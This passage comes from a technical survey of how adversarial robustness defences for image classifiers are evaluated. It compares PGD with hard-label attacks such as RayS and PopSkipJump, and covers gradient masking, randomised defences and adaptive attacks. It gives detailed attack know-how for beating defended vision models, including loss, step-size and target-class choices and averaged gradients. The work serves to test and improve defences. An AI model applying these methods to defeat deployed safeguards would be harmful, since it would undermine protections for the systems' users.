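| Feature Scattering | 70.4 | 67.3 | 54.8 | 55.3 |
| Adversarial Interpolation | 75.3 | 73.6 | 68.9 | 69.0 |

SignHunter failed on the same three defences as PGD. If incorrect gradients had been the only problem, SignHunter should have done much better than PGD, so its failure suggests that the loss itself was leading both attacks in unhelpful directions.

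Cross-entropy cannot be the whole explanation, because switching to the logit difference closed only part of the gap between PGD-100 and RayS. The switch closed 60% of the gap for Feature Scattering, 23% for Adversarial Interpolation and 13% for Sensible Adversarial Training. On Adversarial Interpolation, Square, which uses the same loss as CW-100 but no gradients, left accuracy at 69.0%. A tester who ran both attacks would have obtained consistent results, each more than 30 points above AutoAttack's.

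Chen and Gu note that the logit difference can mislead an attack too. Suppose class B has the second-highest logit at the original image but cannot overtake the true class anywhere within the perturbation limit, while class C starts further behind but can. An attack that always raises the strongest wrong class would target B and fail. RayS succeeds with any wrong label, so it can find an image classified as C without reducing a loss.

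### Step size and target class

Croce and Hein ran PGD on the same three defences with several losses and step sizes, so the effect of the loss can be separated from that of the step size. Each run in the next table had 100 steps and five restarts, except the targeted attack in the last row, which ran once for each of the nine wrong classes. DLR is AutoAttack's difference of logits ratio loss.

| Robust accuracy (%) | Sensible Adversarial Training | Feature Scattering | Adversarial Interpolation |
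|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, cross-entropy, step ε/4 | 58.24 | 66.79 | 71.42 |
| PGD, cross-entropy, step 2ε | 51.29 | 57.31 | 62.52 |
| PGD, logit difference, step ε/4 | 55.90 | 55.30 | 66.61 |
| PGD, logit difference, step 2ε | 50.26 | 48.59 | 57.87 |
| PGD, DLR, step ε/4 | 51.41 | 54.73 | 56.77 |
| PGD, DLR, step 2ε | 48.09 | 46.57 | 46.72 |
| APGD, targeted DLR | 35.93 | 37.29 | 37.54 |

Chen and Gu used a step size of 0.007, slightly less than a quarter of the perturbation limit ε. Increasing the step from ε/4 to 2ε, with the same cross-entropy loss, lowered robust accuracy by 7 to 9.5 points. PGD with small steps must therefore have got stuck, so the search was at fault as well as the loss.

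A step of 2ε crosses the whole box, so after clipping, the attack lands on a corner from any starting point. PGD then effectively searches over sign patterns, as RayS does, but uses the gradient to choose the next pattern. This may be why PGD with the DLR loss and the large step came so close to RayS on Feature Scattering and Adversarial Interpolation. It left robust accuracy at 46.57% and 46.72%, compared with 44.5% and 46.9% for RayS. Croce and Hein describe PGD with such steps as an "informed random search", and suggest that these defences had made the loss surface unsuitable for ordinary gradient-based optimisation.

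On the original adversarially trained network, the large step instead weakened the cross-entropy attack, raising robust accuracy from 44.83% to 46.46%. A tester who had tuned PGD on standard adversarial training would have chosen a smaller step and then wrongly used it on the newer defences.

Choosing a target class accounted for most of the remaining gap. With five restarts, the untargeted version of APGD with the DLR loss left accuracy at 48.41% for Sensible Adversarial Training, 48.96% for Feature Scattering and 49.40% for Adversarial Interpolation. Targeting each wrong class in turn lowered these figures by about 12 points, more than for any other CIFAR-10 network in the comparison. The drop was only 1.75 points for the original adversarially trained network and 0.94 for TRADES. On the newer defences, attacks towards the strongest wrong class near an image apparently often failed, as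 they did with class B in the example above.

Chen and Gu's own explanation is therefore partly right. The choice of loss mattered, but so did the step size and the practice of aiming for the wrong class with the highest score. An attack that corrected all three used the network's gradients and did better than RayS. The gradients were still useful, and the weakness RayS exposed was largely in how common attacks used them.

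Targeting nine classes makes an attack slow, and researchers are still looking for faster ways to avoid these failures. Al-Najjar and Jelasity (2026) note in *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* that AutoAttack's untargeted versions of APGD are fast but less effective. They propose an untargeted version that starts with the cross-entropy and then changes its approach, and report that it is almost as effective as the targeted attack. This kind of improvement would make it easier to follow up a suspicious hard-label result.

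### Hard-label tests of more recent defences

Researchers still use RayS and the older attacks on defended models, but often to compare attacks with one another. SRIBD's public benchmark, *BlackboxBench*, runs its attacks on both undefended and defended networks, and includes eight hard-label attacks, such as Boundary Attack, HopSkipJump and RayS. *DASH* (2026) builds on existing attacks and, on a CIFAR-10 vision transformer, compares its method with two hard-label attacks, RayS and Sign Flip, and with Square and SignHunter. The DPAttack and GuidedRay experiments described earlier also included adversarially trained networks.

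Comparing hard-label attacks can show which is strongest, but it does not by itself check a defence's published robustness. Without a gradient-based result for the same images and perturbation limit, a low success rate could mean that the defence is strong or that the attack was stopped too early. Chen and Gu could identify three overestimates because they ran PGD on the same networks and included two defences whose robustness was already well established.

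## When does the comparison miss gradient obfuscation or give a false alarm?

Comparing PGD with a hard-label attack reveals gradient obfuscation only if misleading gradients weaken PGD so much that the hard-label attack does better, despite using only the model's predicted labels. The comparison can therefore miss obfuscation when the hard-label attack is weak or the defence disrupts both attacks. It gives a false alarm when PGD fails for a reason unrelated to the defence, such as an unsuitable loss, and the tester blames the defence.

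### Weak attacks on masked models

*A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* studies an ordinary classifier with a small denoising network, called a front end, placed before it. Only the front end was trained, on adversarial examples, for at most one epoch at a very low learning rate. The front end barely changes the image and is differentiable everywhere, yet the gradients of the combined network became nearly useless. An adapted attack got around this by ignoring the front end when computing gradients.

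The table shows results for a vision transformer on 200 ImageNet images, with a perturbation limit of 4/255. The finite-difference attack works like PGD but estimates the gradient from changes in the model's scores.

| Accuracy after the attack (%) | Original network | With front end |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0 | 79 |
| APGD and FAB | not run | 48 |
| Square | 18 | 21 |
| Finite-difference attack | 60 | 62 |
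| Adapted attack | not run | 0 |

An attacker could fool the network on every picture, but a tester who compared the finite-difference attack with APGD and FAB might conclude that the gradients were sound, because the gradient-based attacks left 48% accuracy and the finite-difference attack left 62%. The finite-difference attack was too weak to reveal the masking. As the first column shows, it left 60% accuracy even on a network with no robustness at all. Square was strong enough to reveal the masking.

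A black-box attack normally does somewhat worse than PGD. On three adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks without a front end, the finite-difference attack left accuracy 9 to 13 percentage points higher than PGD did. If gradient masking had raised accuracy under PGD by less than this gap, PGD would still have looked stronger, and the comparison would have missed the masking.

Defence papers sometimes overlook whether a hard-label attack had enough queries to converge. *REGroup* (2020) proposes a defence that combines the class rankings of an ensemble of classifiers. The defence was more accurate than an ordinary network under three gradient-free attacks, including Boundary Attack, and the paper concludes that it does not mask gradients. But Boundary Attack can need over a million queries per image to converge, so accuracy under it may be high only because the attack stopped too early.

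### Labels that change from one query to the next

Randomised defences can disrupt gradient-based and query-based attacks at the same time. The front-end experiments included ensembles of three networks that picked one network at random for each query. These are the results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

| Accuracy after the attack (%) | PGD | Square | Adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 0 | 1 | not run |
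| One network with a front end | 88 | 1 | 0 |
| Random choice of three networks | 2 | 76 | not run |
| Random choice of three, with front ends | 89 | 74 | 3 |

The front end stopped PGD but not Square. Choosing at random among three networks stopped Square, because an apparent improvement in score could come from a change of network rather than from the perturbation. PGD still worked against the random choice because the three networks shared an architecture, and the same perturbation usually fooled them all. Combining the front end with the random choice stopped both attacks.

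A careful tester would still have been suspicious of the 15-point gap in the last row. But the gap almost disappeared when the researchers used adversarially trained classifiers in the ensemble. With these classifiers, adding Square to the gradient-based attacks changed the result for only eight of 500 images. This is the ensemble mentioned earlier, which had an accuracy of 90.8% under AutoAttack and 18.2% under the adapted attack.

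AutoAttack's handling of randomised models makes this kind of miss more likely. When it detects a randomised model, it prints a warning and suggests a special version that contains only gradient-based attacks, so a tester who follows the suggestion gets no result from Square. Randomness can also be accidental, since a PyTorch model left in training mode keeps switching off random units and behaves much like a randomised ensemble.

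Hard-label attacks are especially sensitive to random labels because they rely on binary search. On a CIFAR-10 image, each of HopSkipJump's searches takes about 24 queries. If 5% of labels are wrong at random, only 0.95^24, or 29%, of the searches contain no wrong label. A wrong label early in a search sends it into the wrong half of the range, and all later steps stay there. This is why HopSkipJump needed a less precise search for region-based classification, which takes a vote over random points.

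The other part of HopSkipJump, the estimate of the boundary's direction, copes much better. Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause (2021), in *PopSkipJump*, derived how many labels the estimate needs. If random errors change a share ν of the labels, the number rises by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-2\nu)^2},$$

which is only 1.23 when ν is 5%. They also measured the effect on the whole attack by changing labels at random on an MNIST network. The table gives median l2 distances divided by the square root of the number of input values:

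| Labels changed at random | HopSkipJump | HopSkipJump, majority of three queries | PopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
| 5% | 0.022 | 0.007 | 0.006 |
| 10% | 0.036 | 0.013 | 0.006 |

With 5% of labels changed, HopSkipJump's perturbations were almost four times as large, so a tester would have greatly overestimated the network's robustness. Repeating every query three times nearly solved the problem at 5% but not at 10%, and took more than twice as many queries as PopSkipJump.

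PopSkipJump replaces the binary search with a search that allows for wrong labels. It keeps a probability distribution over the boundary's position, how sharply the labels change there, and how often labels are wrong regardless of position. It queries the point expected to be most informative, updates the distribution and repeats. The search stops when further queries would not reduce the number needed for the direction estimate by more than the number they add. PopSkipJump then calculates how many labels it needs to match HopSkipJump's noise-free accuracy.

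In real randomised defences, the labels are most random near the boundary, where HopSkipJump makes its queries. HopSkipJump tests points so close to the boundary that the two labels can be almost equally likely on either side. When the test distance is very small, halving it roughly quadruples the number of labels needed. For a CIFAR-10 image, PopSkipJump increases the test distance from 1/3,072 of the current perturbation to about 0.55 of it. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that this increase did not harm HopSkipJump on ordinary networks.

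The PopSkipJump paper tested the attack on networks that randomly switched off units, added noise to the image, or cropped and resized it. After the same number of steps, PopSkipJump's perturbations were about as small as HopSkipJump's on the same networks without randomness. The randomness therefore added almost no robustness, though at high noise levels an attack could take a million queries. These l2 results don't show how well the attack would work under an l-infinity limit.

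RayS has a different weakness with random labels, because it never increases its best radius. If a midpoint in its binary search gets a wrong label by chance, RayS records a radius smaller than the true distance to the boundary and rejects later directions that would have been real improvements. The attack appears successful from the recorded radius, but the final image usually gets the correct label when the tester checks it again.

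Chance can also cause false alarms in a simpler way. If a model misclassifies an unaltered image 5% of the time, an attack that makes 90 queries near that image has a 99% chance of getting at least one wrong label. An attack that stops at the first wrong label would then report success. A tester should therefore query each final image many times and compare the model's error rate on it with the error rate on the original image.

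### Passing all five checks

Gradient-based attacks can break Parametric Noise Injection, a defence whose designers reported none of the five warning signs described earlier. The defence adds random noise to a network's weights or internal signals and learns how much noise to use during adversarial training. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) trained a ResNet-50 with and without the noise on 100 ImageNet classes. They attacked it with FGSM, with ten steps of PGD, and with the same PGD attack using the average of 25 gradients at each step, all with a perturbation limit of 4/255.

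| Robust accuracy (%) | FGSM | PGD | PGD with averaged gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training only | 61.72 | 50.94 | not needed |
| With noise in the weights | 71.24 | 60.60 | 44.50 |

The noise appeared to raise robust accuracy by almost ten points. When the attack averaged out the noise, robust accuracy was six points lower than for the network without noise. Popovic and colleagues tried four other versions of the defence at this limit, and all four raised robust accuracy under ordinary PGD but lowered it under averaged gradients.

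The warning signs probably failed here because the masking was partial. Noise weakened PGD by about 16 points, but PGD still found many adversarial examples and remained stronger than FGSM. To beat it, a black-box attack would have had to come within 16 points of the averaged-gradient attack under the same noise. Popovic and colleagues did not repeat all five checks on their own networks or run a hard-label attack, so it is unknown whether RayS or PopSkipJump would have revealed the masking. They recommend adding averaged gradients to the checks, but note that even this may not cover every case.

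*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) argues that gradient masking is a matter of degree, whereas most tests give a yes-or-no answer, and proposes several ways to measure its extent. Parametric Noise Injection supports this view, because its gradients were useful enough to pass a yes-or-no test but still misled the evaluation enough to reverse the paper's conclusion about the defence.

Researchers still use the five signs as a complete test. In *Towards Robust Spiking Neural Networks*, Zhang, Hu and Min (2025) propose a training method for spiking networks, in which neurons communicate by all-or-nothing pulses. They list the five signs in a table and mark the method as passing each one. They generated their black-box examples on a substitute model. This attack is usually weaker than querying the target directly, so the white-box attacks unsurprisingly did better. For the random-sampling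 check, they point out that FGSM and PGD succeeded but report no random samples.

Spiking networks also raise a problem that the five signs do not address. The derivative of a pulse is zero almost everywhere, so training and attacks both use the derivative of a smooth substitute, called a surrogate gradient. *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2025) warns that an attack may be ineffective if it uses the same substitute as the training, and so tries several substitutes until one succeeds. With a poor substitute, PGD can still beat FGSM and improve with a larger ε while missing many adversarial examples.

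### Models that reject inputs or optimise before answering

Some systems refuse to classify certain inputs, so a tester must decide how a hard-label attack should treat a refusal. On the toy classifier from the first section, raising both input values by t reduces class A's lead over B to 2 − 25t. If the system rejects any input whose two largest logits differ by less than 0.25, it returns A up to t = 0.07, rejects everything between 0.07 and 0.09, and returns the wrong label B beyond 0.09.

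With a perturbation limit of 0.1, an attacker can therefore fool the system. But a hard-label attack on the classifier alone would stop at the decision boundary, t = 0.08, where the system rejects the input, and the tester would record a failure. Most attacks that minimise distance have this problem, since they end at the boundary, where the classifier is least certain. If the attack instead counts rejections as successes, it stops at 0.07 without producing a wrong label that the system accepts.

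The attack should count a wrong label as a success only if the detector accepts the image. In this example, the attack then reaches 0.09. This requirement can make the attack hard to start, because HopSkipJump normally begins with random noise that the model misclassifies, and a detector may reject all such images. Starting from a real photograph of another class is more likely to work.

Defences that run an optimisation loop for every input are a problem mainly because they need so much computation. If each classification takes 100 optimisation steps, running RayS with 40,000 queries on each of 1,000 images takes four billion steps. Using fewer queries saves time but weakens the hard-label attack, so the comparison is more likely to miss gradient obfuscation. If the loop starts from a random point, the same input may also get different labels on different runs.

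### Attacks that fail without a defence

PGD can do worse than a hard-label attack because it took too few steps, used a poor step size, or had its effective perturbation limit reduced by preprocessing. The precautions described earlier prevent most of these false alarms, but even experienced testers make such mistakes. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) had to correct an earlier version of *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*. Each stage of their attack measured the perturbation from the previous stage's output instead of from the original image, so the final perturbations were ten times the limit. Stanislav Fort, one of the defence's inventors, found the error. For the new version, the team checked the saved adversarial examples with a separate script, as recommended earlier.

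A stronger attack can also look weaker when the tester measures something other than what the attack optimises. In *Fluently Lying*, Kang and Baek (2026) attacked a spiking network that locates objects in photographs. Ten steps of PGD lowered its mean average precision, a standard measure of accuracy, from 0.528 to 0.042, while 100 steps of APGD lowered it only to 0.056. But both attacks minimised the total confidence of the detections, and APGD removed 89% of the detections, compared with 29% for PGD. APGD's smaller effect on accuracy is therefore little evidence of misleading gradients. The difference in accuracy was also smaller than the variation of up to 0.03 that Kang and Baek saw between runs on unaltered images.

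Gradient attacks can also fail because of the loss itself. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (Mahmood, Verma and colleagues, 2025) trained ordinary, undefended networks to decide whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a paper ballot. With a perturbation limit of 255/255, an attacker can replace any image with any other, so true robust accuracy is zero. Yet PGD with the cross-entropy loss left one ResNet-20 with 16.6% accuracy, and APGD, normally the stronger attack, left 64.4%.

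The network was so confident that its gradients rounded to zero, as they did on the toy classifier with scaled logits. The gradient was zero for one image with logits of 49.2 and −48.6, but nonzero for a similar-looking image with logits of 18.5 and −18.1. Mahmood and colleagues fixed the attack by maximising the difference between the logits instead of the full DLR loss, which requires at least three classes.

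The next table compares the two losses on a ResNet-20 trained only on clear marks and one that also trained on ambiguous marks:

| Robust accuracy under APGD (%) | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 | ε = 64/255 | ε = 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous marks, cross-entropy | 16.8 | 30.4 | 64.5 | 64.4 |
| Ambiguous marks, logit difference | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Clear marks only, cross-entropy | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
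| Clear marks only, logit difference | 100 | 100 | 50.0 | 0 |

On the network trained with ambiguous marks, the cross-entropy result was wrong at every perturbation limit. On the other network, cross-entropy failed just as clearly at 255/255, but correcting the loss made no difference at 8/255. The failure at 255/255 correctly indicated a problem with the gradients, but the robust accuracy measured at the usual limit of 8/255 may still have been accurate. If an unlimited attack fails, it is broken, and the tester has to repair it to find out whether the main result changes.

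Mahmood and colleagues call this gradient masking, and believe they were the first to observe it in classifiers without a defence. *MUTEN* (2021) had already noted that masking can arise from a network's natural properties as well as from deliberate defences. Masking in an undefended network isn't gradient obfuscation in the sense used here. If someone had added a defence to the ballot network, a successful hard-label attack would have revealed a problem that existed before the defence. Running PGD on the undefended network as well would keep the tester from blaming the defence for it.

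### Do imbalanced gradients count as masking?

The logit difference can mislead an attack too. Its gradient is the sum of two terms,

$$\nabla_x\left(z_{\text{wrong}}-z_{\text{true}}\right)=\nabla_x z_{\text{wrong}}+\nabla_x\left(-z_{\text{true}}\right),$$

where z_true is the logit of the true class and z_wrong the largest logit of any other class. When the terms point in opposite directions, the larger one determines where the attack goes. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Imbalanced Gradients*, describe cases in which this is the wrong way.

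In a model with one input value, moving right from the original input might at first lower the true class's logit by 3 per unit and a rival's by 1. The rival's logit minus the true class's then rises by 2 per unit, so PGD moves right. If the true class's logit soon stops falling while the rival's continues to fall, the label never changes. Moving left widens the true class's lead at first, but the rival could overtake it further on, in which case an attack that maximises only the rival's logit would go left and succeed.

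To measure the imbalance, Ma, Huang and colleagues take the input values at which the two terms disagree and divide them into those where z_wrong has the larger effect and those where z_true does. They add up the sizes of the combined gradient over each group, giving r₁ and r₂, and compute

$$\text{imbalance ratio}=\max\left(\frac{r_1}{r_2},\,\frac{r_2}{r_1}\right).$$

The ratio was high for Sensible Adversarial Training, Feature Scattering and Adversarial Interpolation, the same three defences that RayS had found to be much less robust than they appeared under PGD. On these networks, 20 steps of PGD succeeded more often when maximising z_wrong alone than when maximising the full difference, whereas the full difference worked better on standard adversarial training, which had a low ratio. Imbalance is therefore another possible explanation, besides step size and target class, for PGD's failure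 on the three defences.

Ma, Huang and colleagues propose an attack that maximises one of the two terms for the first part of each run, alternating terms between restarts, and then maximises the full difference. In their tests, six of 17 defences had a robust accuracy more than two points lower under this attack than under the best single attack used for comparison. They name label smoothing, which trains a network to be less certain of the correct label, as a major cause.

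They classify imbalanced gradients as a new type of gradient masking, distinct from obfuscated gradients, and state that the usual checks cannot detect them. The last claim is too strong, because one of the usual checks is to look for a black-box attack that beats a white-box one, and RayS beat PGD on the three defences above.

Whether imbalance counts as masking depends on how masking is defined. The gradients of these networks are correct, and an attack that combines them differently can use them, so in one sense no gradient information is hidden. But a defence's training method can create the imbalance, which makes the robustness estimate too high, just as a rounded or noisy gradient does. Testers can avoid the dispute over definitions by reporting exactly which attack, loss and step size failed, because others can check a result such as "PGD with the logit difference missed these images"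 under any definition.

### Adaptive attacks or a standard check?

Many researchers argue that a defence needs to be tested with an adaptive attack, one designed specifically for that defence. Athalye and colleagues define it as an attack built after the defence is complete, by an attacker who knows how the defence works and is limited only by the rules of the test. If the defence changes, the attacker has to adapt again.

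Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues made the best-known case for adaptive attacks in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). They circumvented 13 defences from leading machine-learning conferences, although the original papers had already tried adaptive attacks. Some strategies worked on several defences, but none would have worked on all 13. They concluded that testers cannot automate adaptive attacks and always have to tune them to the defence. On this argument, a standard hard-label attack is insufficient because it is automated and not tuned to the defence.

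Such a test is still useful despite this argument. An adaptive attack depends on how well the tester understands the defence, and the designers of a defence may not look for a flaw they don't suspect. RayS needed no such understanding to show that three published results were far too high. A failed hard-label attack is much less informative, because the defence may have disrupted the attack, as the randomised ensembles did with Square.

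Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues tested a defence called "ensemble everything everywhere", which is a useful recent case for both views. (The first version of their report was titled *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*.) The defence makes several noisy copies of an image at different resolutions and gives them all to one network. It then combines predictions from several of the network's layers using an operation called CrossMax. CrossMax subtracts each layer's highest score from that layer's scores, then subtracts each class's highest remaining score across the layers from that class's scores, and returns the third-highest result for each class.

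AutoAttack left a robust accuracy of 61.8% on CIFAR-10 and 47.9% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The defence's gradients also produced recognisable features of the target class, which many people had taken as a sign of real robustness. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues improved the attack in stages, using 100 images from each dataset and a perturbation limit of 8/255:

| Robust accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
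|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 61.8 | 47.9 |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0 | 34.6 |
| Gradients from a copy that averages the layers instead of using CrossMax | 32.6 | 22.2 |
| Gradients also averaged over the noise | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| More steps, more averaging and a different loss | 11.3 | 13.8 |

Running PGD for longer showed that AutoAttack's estimate of robust accuracy was too high, and required no knowledge of the defence. But on CIFAR-10 this accounted for only about 8 points of the eventual 50-point drop in robust accuracy. The largest single drop, 21 points, came from replacing CrossMax, which the testers could do only because they had worked out which part of the defence was masking the gradients. None of the techniques was new, and Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues think that breaking defences is now mostly a matter of applying known methods carefully. This suggests that standard checks could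 cover more of the work than they once did.

They did not run a hard-label attack. The defence adds random noise to every query, so HopSkipJump and RayS would probably have had the same trouble with it as with other randomised models. A standard hard-label check saves the time spent studying the defence, but it has no clear advantage in computing time. The final attack used up to 400 steps with up to 100 gradients each, or up to 40,000 gradient computations per image, and RayS's budget on defended networks was 40,000 queries.

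Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues also used a test, proposed by Zimmermann and colleagues, of whether an attack is strong enough for a particular defence. The tester keeps the defended network but retrains its final layer so that every input is guaranteed to have an adversarial example nearby. An adequate attack should then find one every time. The attack from the defence's original evaluation found them for only 60% of inputs. A tester could run a hard-label attack on the same modified network. If it also missed many of the adversarial examples, its failure on the real defence would be little evidence that the defence is robust.
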